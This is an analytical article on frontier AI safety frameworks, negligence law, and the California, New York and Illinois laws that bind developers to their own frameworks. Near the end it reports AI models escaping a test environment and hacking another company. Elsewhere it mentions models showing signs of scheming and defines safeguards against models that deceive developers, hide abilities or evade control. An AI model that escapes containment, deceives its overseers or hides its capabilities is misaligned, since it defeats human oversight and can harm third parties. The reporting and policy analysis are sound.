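# Industry-defined standards of reasonable care in advanced AI, and government enforcement of a developer's own safety commitments

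## Safety frameworks and the idea of reasonable care

In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer of very capable AI models sets out which dangers it tests for, which results will make it act, and which safeguards it will then apply. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. The European Union and California now treat them as a way to hold developers accountable, as Zhu notes in *Silent Revision* (2026). They may also matter in an ordinary lawsuit, where a court asks whether a firm that caused harm took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible firm would take in the same circumstances.

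Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two such thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>. American bills often add a test of training cost or company revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

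### What a framework contains

Most frameworks share a conditional structure, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes in two parts. The company sets in advance the level of capability at which a model would be too dangerous to develop or release without further protection, and it commits to add that protection, or to stop, once a model reaches that level. The frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk. For example, testers can measure how much a model helps people with the steps of a biological attack, but nobody can directly measure how likely it is to contribute to one.

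Anthropic applied such a rule to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises one of the tests, a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The gap between the groups' scores estimates what the model adds, but with so few people in each group, a couple of unusually able participants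 could shift it.

*Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy called for the stricter safeguards if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below, so the trial did not have to prove the model dangerous. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it turned the safeguards on because, according to its *Frontier Red Team*, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the safeguards for this threshold, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), checks on who may be exempt from them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model.

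The current version of the threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Deciding whether a model has crossed it still requires judgment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold but concedes that it is hard to say so with full confidence.

Other developers set the threshold differently. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the comparable tier begins where a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's wording has no baseline year. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's, even if both companies applied their own rules correctly.

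### From the first policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

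Governments then asked the rest of the industry for the same thing. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the level they had defined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by late 2025. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, and Zhu, writing in September 2026, gives the number as twelve.

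METR compared the twelve documents in December 2025. All contained safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Nine defined capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The presence of an element is weak evidence of its quality. xAI's framework has thresholds, for example, but xAI still received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

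In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. A later revision added that Anthropic remains free to pause if it sees fit.

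By then the larger developers were also writing separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet the baseline requirements of California and EU law. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic likewise has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. "The company's safety commitments" can therefore refer to either document, and a developer that breaks a promise in the voluntary one does not necessarily violate the one written for the regulator.

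### Negligence

Long before any of these statutes, courts judged dangerous conduct under the general law of negligence. Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

If criminals use an AI model to disable a hospital's computers and patients are harmed, patients who sue the developer must first show that it owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. Courts readily find this duty where a firm's own conduct creates a foreseeable danger of physical injury, but less readily where a third person chose to do the damage. The patients must then show breach, meaning that the developer fell short of reasonable care, perhaps by releasing the model without a safeguard that a sensible developer would have used. To prove causation,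 they must show that the attack would not have succeeded without the breach, which is hard if the criminals could have used another company's model, and that the link between the breach and the injury is close enough for the law to recognise. Finally, there must be damage, so even a reckless release gives no one a claim if it happens to hurt nobody.

A safety framework bears mainly on breach. The test there is objective, so a developer's sincere belief that it was being careful is no defence. American courts sometimes express the test as a comparison of costs, after an opinion by Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

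*B* < *P* × *L*

As a hypothetical example, if an unguarded model has a one in 500 chance of contributing to a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $2 million, and a developer that declines to spend $1 million on a filter that would prevent it has been negligent. With frontier AI, the probability, *P*, is hard to estimate because there is no record of past catastrophes, and much of the relevant evidence comes from tests like the bioweapon trial, which the developer chose, ran and interpreted. A framework shows what the developer thought worth testing and which precautions it considered feasible. The law of custom deals with the separate question of how far a court should defer to those judgments or to the practice of the rest of the industry.

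Liability of this kind applies after harm occurs, and firms take care because they expect to pay if they do not. Regulation applies beforehand, so an inspector can fine a firm for a missing safeguard even if nobody has been harmed. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability has the advantage where firms understand their risks better than officials do, since it lets them choose their own precautions. Regulation has the advantage where a firm could not pay for the worst harm it might cause, or might never be sued, because the threat of damages is then a much weaker deterrent. Both conditions hold in frontier AI, where developers know far more about their models than any agency does and the possible harms are very large. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes a single incident with more than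 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The combination is one reason to look for arrangements that use a firm's knowledge and still bind it before harm occurs.

### Five ways to divide the work

Under **self-regulation**, firms write and police their own rules without legal compulsion, as Anthropic did with its early Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. The judgment may well have been right, and the company deserves credit for publishing the lapse, but the same firm wrote the rule, found the breach, assessed it and changed the rule.

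Under **enforced self-regulation**, a firm writes the rules for its own operations and the state punishes breaches. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, a regulator approves each company's rules or sends them back as too lax, and violating the approved rules is an offence. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can penalise violations, but no regulator has to approve the framework.

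Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard account of **management-based regulation** in a 2003 article of that name. Under this approach, the law requires a firm to study its hazards and plan for them, but lets the firm choose the technical measures. In food safety, one of their cases, a meat plant must identify where contamination could enter its process, set controls at those points and keep records for inspectors. Management-based regulation overlaps with enforced self-regulation, and SB 53 fits both. Ayres and Braithwaite focused on who writes the binding rule, while Coglianese and Lazer focused on the stage of a firm's activity at which the law intervenes.

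In **co-regulation**, industry and government write the rules together, and government can enforce or replace them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. Signing is voluntary. Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act, while a developer that does not sign must show compliance in other ways.

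A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The operator has the burden of persuading someone who can reject it. For example, an oil company may not operate a platform in British waters until the safety regulator has accepted its safety case.

### Why let the firm write the standard?

The usual argument for letting developers define reasonable care starts from the fact that they know more about their models than governments do. The bioweapon trial needed a copy of Claude without its safeguards, which only Anthropic could supply, and the company ran most of its tests of Claude Opus 5 in-house. Governments do know more than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's ability to attack computer networks, and CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to examine models from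 five developers before release. But an agency that depends on such agreements sees only what the developer has agreed to show it.

Speed is another reason. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he wrote that any framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in a committee analysis for the California State Assembly). Companies can at least change their own documents quickly. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Even so, the company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a legislature would hardly do better. Pistillo describes how OpenAI's first framework fell behind. OpenAI wrote it when GPT-4 was its latest model, and within about a year its newer models showed signs of scheming,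 the covert pursuit of goals of their own, which the framework did not cover. Frequent revisions, however, can also relax a firm's promises, as one of Anthropic's nine versions did when it removed the pause, so the number of revisions does not show whether a firm is keeping up with the technology.

Firms also focus on different risks. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while Amazon's covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A single detailed rulebook would fit one of them badly. Companies like this argument because it leaves the decisions with them.

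The statutes' resemblance to industry practice also has a political explanation. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This doesn't show that industry practice was careful enough. GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* warns against relying on self-regulation alone because, under competitive pressure, one company's poor precautions weaken its rivals' reasons to take good ones. If industry practice becomes less careful, a legal standard copied from it will also become weaker.

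If a law only holds each developer to its own safety commitments, a company that promised a great deal and missed one item breaks the law, while one that promised little and did little complies, even though its models may be more dangerous. Under negligence law, a court would instead judge both companies by what a careful developer would have done. The question is when a company's own promises become a sound measure of what the law should require.

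## State laws that require a developer to follow its own framework

California was the first state to hold frontier developers legally accountable for breaking their own safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will impose the same duty a year later. Each law requires large developers to write down how they manage the most serious risks, publish the document and follow it, but none sets how safe a model has to be.

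After the fight over SB 1047, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 then lost several of its stricter parts before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the concessions to the bill's opponents. The sponsors dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

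### Who SB 53 covers

The Act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework, so a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue would not need one.

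Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller firm that ignores these duties faces no fine under the Act.

The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

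- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If criminals used a model to disable a hospital's computers and directed each step themselves, the attack would arguably not count, because humans were supervising the model. An attack that the model ran alone would count only if it passed the threshold for casualties or damage. A company's promises about discriminatory outputs would probably not be enforceable under SB 53 even if they appeared in the same document as its framework, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

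### What the law fixes and what the firm decides

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
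4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to serious incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that these processes happen;
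10. managing the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The list sets the topics a framework must cover but leaves almost all of the content, including the thresholds, to the developer. One company could set its biological threshold at a model's ability to help novices, and another at its ability to help trained scientists. One could test for this with a controlled trial and the other with a written quiz, and both could comply. The fifth topic requires a company only to describe its approach to using outside testers, not to hire any.

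The law is stricter about disclosure. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. Before or when it releases each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from in-house use of its models. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

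Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act does not require a developer's commitments to meet any standard of adequacy. In its view, a company could lawfully declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. The committee analysis supports that reading, since it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. However, the Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a statement that a company has no protocols is hard to fit within that definition. The definition would do little to exclude a framework with only minimal protocols.

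According to the Act's opening findings, public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no operative section imposes a duty of care. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois statute, which has the same basic design, to federal securities law, under which companies disclose facts and investors judge the product for themselves. The comparison fits the disclosure rules but leaves out the duty to comply. Under securities law, a company can usually change plans it has disclosed to investors as long as it did not mislead them, whereas under SB 53 a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law even if it never said anything false.

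### Complying, amending and telling the truth

The central duty is for a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. "Implement" presumably means setting up the staff and procedures the framework describes, and "comply with" means following it in particular decisions. A company that created a safety committee but, contrary to its framework, released a model without consulting it would have implemented the framework but not complied with it.

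A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the Act does not require the justification to be good. For example, a company whose framework requires eight weeks of outside testing could amend it to require four, give competition as the reason, and release a model after four weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this a serious flaw because a company can drop a commitment "even at the expense of public safety". The company would still have to disclose the change publicly, and a justification that misrepresented the danger could be unlawful.

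The Act also does not specify which version of the framework binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish a change. A company could change its rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the earlier, published version still applied at release, because the framework a company must follow is the one it must publish. The company could answer that the Act plainly provides for changes made before publication.

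SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make them about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers also may not make them about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If an executive announces in good faith that the company completed all required tests because an internal tracking system showed them as complete, the company has a defence only if relying on that system was reasonable.

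This exception covers statements, not the duty to comply. A company that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a test can therefore violate the Act, even though its statement that it had complied was lawful.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California has no such clause, which leaves private claimants some room to argue that a violation supports a claim under other state laws. SB 53 does let certain employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess,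 manage or address the risk of serious incidents. The legislature removed contractors from it before the bill passed.

People injured by a model would have to rely mainly on negligence claims. The Act helps them slightly because it provides that its duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies, so a developer cannot claim that the statute releases it from its ordinary duty of care.

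### Turning one sentence into a case

The rule behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which predates SB 53, shows what an enforcement action would involve. It called for those safeguards unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the weapons threshold. Suppose a large developer has this rule in its framework today and releases a model without the stricter safeguards. To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would have to prove four things:

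1. The company was a large frontier developer and the model was a frontier model.
2. The rule was part of the company's frontier AI framework when it released the model.
3. The model had reached the threshold, or the company had not established that it was far enough below.
4. The company released the model without a safeguard that the rule required.

The second element could be harder to prove than it looks, because some developers now keep one document for regulators and another for their own broader policies. A company would say that only the document for regulators is its framework under the Act. The Attorney General might reply that the statutory definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols", covers both.

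How hard the third element is to prove depends heavily on the rule's wording. Proving that a model had reached the threshold would take expert evidence about its capabilities, probably from new tests. Under Anthropic's wording, the Attorney General need only show from the company's own records that it had not ruled out the danger. If the rule instead began "if we determine that a model has reached the threshold", the Attorney General would have to prove what the company had determined, and a company that never reached a conclusion might have broken no rule.

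The fourth element is straightforward if the framework names the safeguards, such as a classifier that screens questions about pathogens. If the framework promises only "appropriate" protection, experts would dispute what was appropriate, much as they would in a negligence trial. A developer that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to keep its framework vague.

The Attorney General would not have to prove that anyone was harmed, that the missing safeguard would have prevented harm, or that the company was careless. This makes the case much easier to win than the hospital patients' negligence claim. But if the framework did not require the safeguard, the company would not have breached the framework, however reckless the release was.

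### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act went further than SB 53. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required developers both to publish a safety protocol and to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. The safeguards requirement was close to a statutory standard of reasonable care, which a court could have applied regardless of what the developer had promised. The original penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. An earlier version also required audits, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed that requirement after months of heavy industry influence.

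Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with text modelled on California's law and removed the general duty to guard against unreasonable risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation had presented RAISE as the better alternative to SB 53 only months earlier.

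The amended Act still differs from California's law. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics (New York State Senate, 2026), while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This gives New York a better argument against a framework with little detail. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it, with power to make rules and charge developers for the cost. Those rules could require more reporting, but it is less clear that they could require more safety. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would settle this by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill would restore part of what the amendment removed, but regulators would define the standard in advance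 instead of leaving it to a court.

The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Its framework duty copies California's almost word for word, but Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm that has no financial interest in the developer. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and the developer must publish the report with permitted redactions. The auditor checks the developer against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center notes, so a weak framework can pass.

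The enacted texts compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities | Same thresholds as California |
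| Duty to comply with it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
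| Who may sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the state does not examine the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

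*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. For a company already following SB 53, the main new requirements are faster incident reports, state fees and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

### Would a million-dollar penalty deter anyone?

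A simple calculation suggests that the penalties are too small to matter by themselves. If *p* is the probability that the state detects and proves a violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking its framework, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when:

*p* × *F* > *G*

The following figures are illustrative. The smallest company that needs a framework earns just over $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month. Suppose its framework requires a test that would delay a new model by a month. Existing products would still earn money and some customers would wait, so assume the delay costs the company a tenth of a month's revenue, about $4.2 million. Assume also a one in four chance that the state proves the violation and wins the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected fine is then $250,000, about one-seventeenth of the cost of the delay.

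Better detection would not solve the problem, because even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would be less than the $4.2 million cost of a month's delay. The $10 million cap in the earlier version of SB 53 would have raised the expected fine to $2.5 million, which is still too low. The gap is wider for larger companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $12 billion, the same assumptions put the cost of a month's delay at $100 million, while the expected fine stays at $250,000.

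The total fine depends heavily on how courts count violations, since none of the three laws defines a violation for this purpose. A court might treat a skipped test as one violation, or as one for each model, each missed step or each day. With the figures for the smaller company, the expected fine would exceed the cost of delay at 17 violations in California and at seven in New York or Illinois, if every violation after the first counted as a later one. The New York and Illinois legislatures set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements, so a developer would argue that they would have done the same for frameworks if they had wanted those fines to build up by the day.

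The usual reply is that a company stands to lose more than the fine. An investigation would itself be a burden, because the California Attorney General can subpoena documents and question witnesses under general investigative powers. It could also expose internal arguments about safety that injured people could later use against the company.

An injunction, a court order to stop unlawful conduct, could also take away the gain from an early release. SB 53 does not authorize the Attorney General to seek one for breach of a framework, but California's Unfair Competition Law allows the state to seek one against unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 would presumably qualify. However, a company can release a model in a day, and the state is unlikely to reach a court before the release unless someone inside the company has warned it.

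Reputation is probably the largest of these costs. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists lost goodwill among AI users alongside the state's penalties. If *R* stands for every loss other than the fine that follows a proven violation, the condition becomes:

*p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*

*R* would have to be about $16 million for the company with $500 million in revenue and about $400 million for the company with $12 billion, or roughly 3 per cent of a year's revenue in each case. Unlike a capped fine, a reputational loss can grow with the company. A loss of 3 per cent is plausible if hospitals, banks or government agencies cancel contracts after a finding that the developer broke a safety law. It is less plausible if customers regard the violation as a paperwork problem. There is not yet a record of court findings under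 these laws from which to estimate how customers will react.

Under the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors also breach their duties to a company if they knowingly cause it to break the law, even if the violation is profitable after the fine. This rule constrains a board that openly discusses a clear breach. It has less effect when the framework is vague enough for the company's lawyers to say that the release complied.

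Given these figures, the state penalties work mainly by publicly establishing that a company broke its own commitments. Detection and clear drafting therefore matter more than the size of the fine, at least until legislators are willing to raise it substantially. A penalty set as a share of revenue would work better because it would grow with the gain from breaking the rule.

### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

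Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Both are called pre-emption. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

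An executive order directs federal agencies and does not repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal pre-emption effort since that order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the order itself, but an agency can sometimes override state law through regulation, though only if Congress has authorized it. The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, so the order still creates legal risk for the states.

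The most developed proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft would suspend state laws on AI *development*. The framework duties in California, New York and Illinois would be obvious candidates for suspension, since they govern how a company tests and secures its models. The ban on false statements might be more likely to survive, because it resembles ordinary consumer protection.

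According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, while Illinois requires one a year and California requires none. House Democrats nevertheless rejected the draft within hours of its release, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

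OpenAI has instead endorsed the template that the three states share as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A federal law based on this template could strengthen or weaken the present rules, depending on which state's version Congress copied. If Congress adopted SB 53 and barred the states from adding to it, Illinois could no longer require audits.

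California and New York may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but only in place of their own reporting duties. Illinois, by contrast, treats a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with its whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets that standard. The federal standard must include outside audits of risk assessments and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's.

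By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law displacing the state statutes. Smith (2026) predicts in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democratic gains in the November midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. A developer covered by SB 53 has to keep following its published framework until Congress displaces the law or a court strikes it down. New York's deadline is 1 January 2027.

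## The first alleged breaches of a legally binding framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. In September it alleged that the reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra lacked risk ratings that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI says it complied both times, and no court has ruled on either accusation.

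### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a level for models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the release's technical report, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

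A High rating triggers several protections. One is a set of safeguards against misalignment for models that OpenAI uses on a large scale in-house, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

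OpenAI had written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant that a model needs the safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson said that proxy tests and the company's own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

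Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Two other AI safety commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own account.

OpenAI's reading fits the safeguards' purpose, because a model that can hack but loses track of a task after an hour is much less likely to escape or to sabotage months of research. But OpenAI concedes that its wording could suggest the broader duty, and courts usually give more weight to how a reader would understand a text than to what its author privately meant. OpenAI's reading also replaces the High rating, which the company had already assigned, with a trigger that it could not measure well.

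OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether the mixed results in the card amount to such autonomy. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by Irregular, a security firm.

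OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but when it could not reliably measure autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

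If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI has few arguments left. The company monitored internal use of the model and believed the results pointed to a low propensity for misalignment. But it reviewed activity only after it occurred, and it conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

Calvin also complained that OpenAI had not updated its framework before the release. SB 53 would have allowed such a change with a published justification. OpenAI might argue that its note served as a justified update, because it gave both the narrower meaning and a reason on the day of release. But the company presented the note as a clarification and left the rewording to "future versions" of the framework.

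The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The models had worked alone for days, so Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. His question is fair for the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, because they seem to meet OpenAI's own condition for safeguards. But the incident doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

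### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

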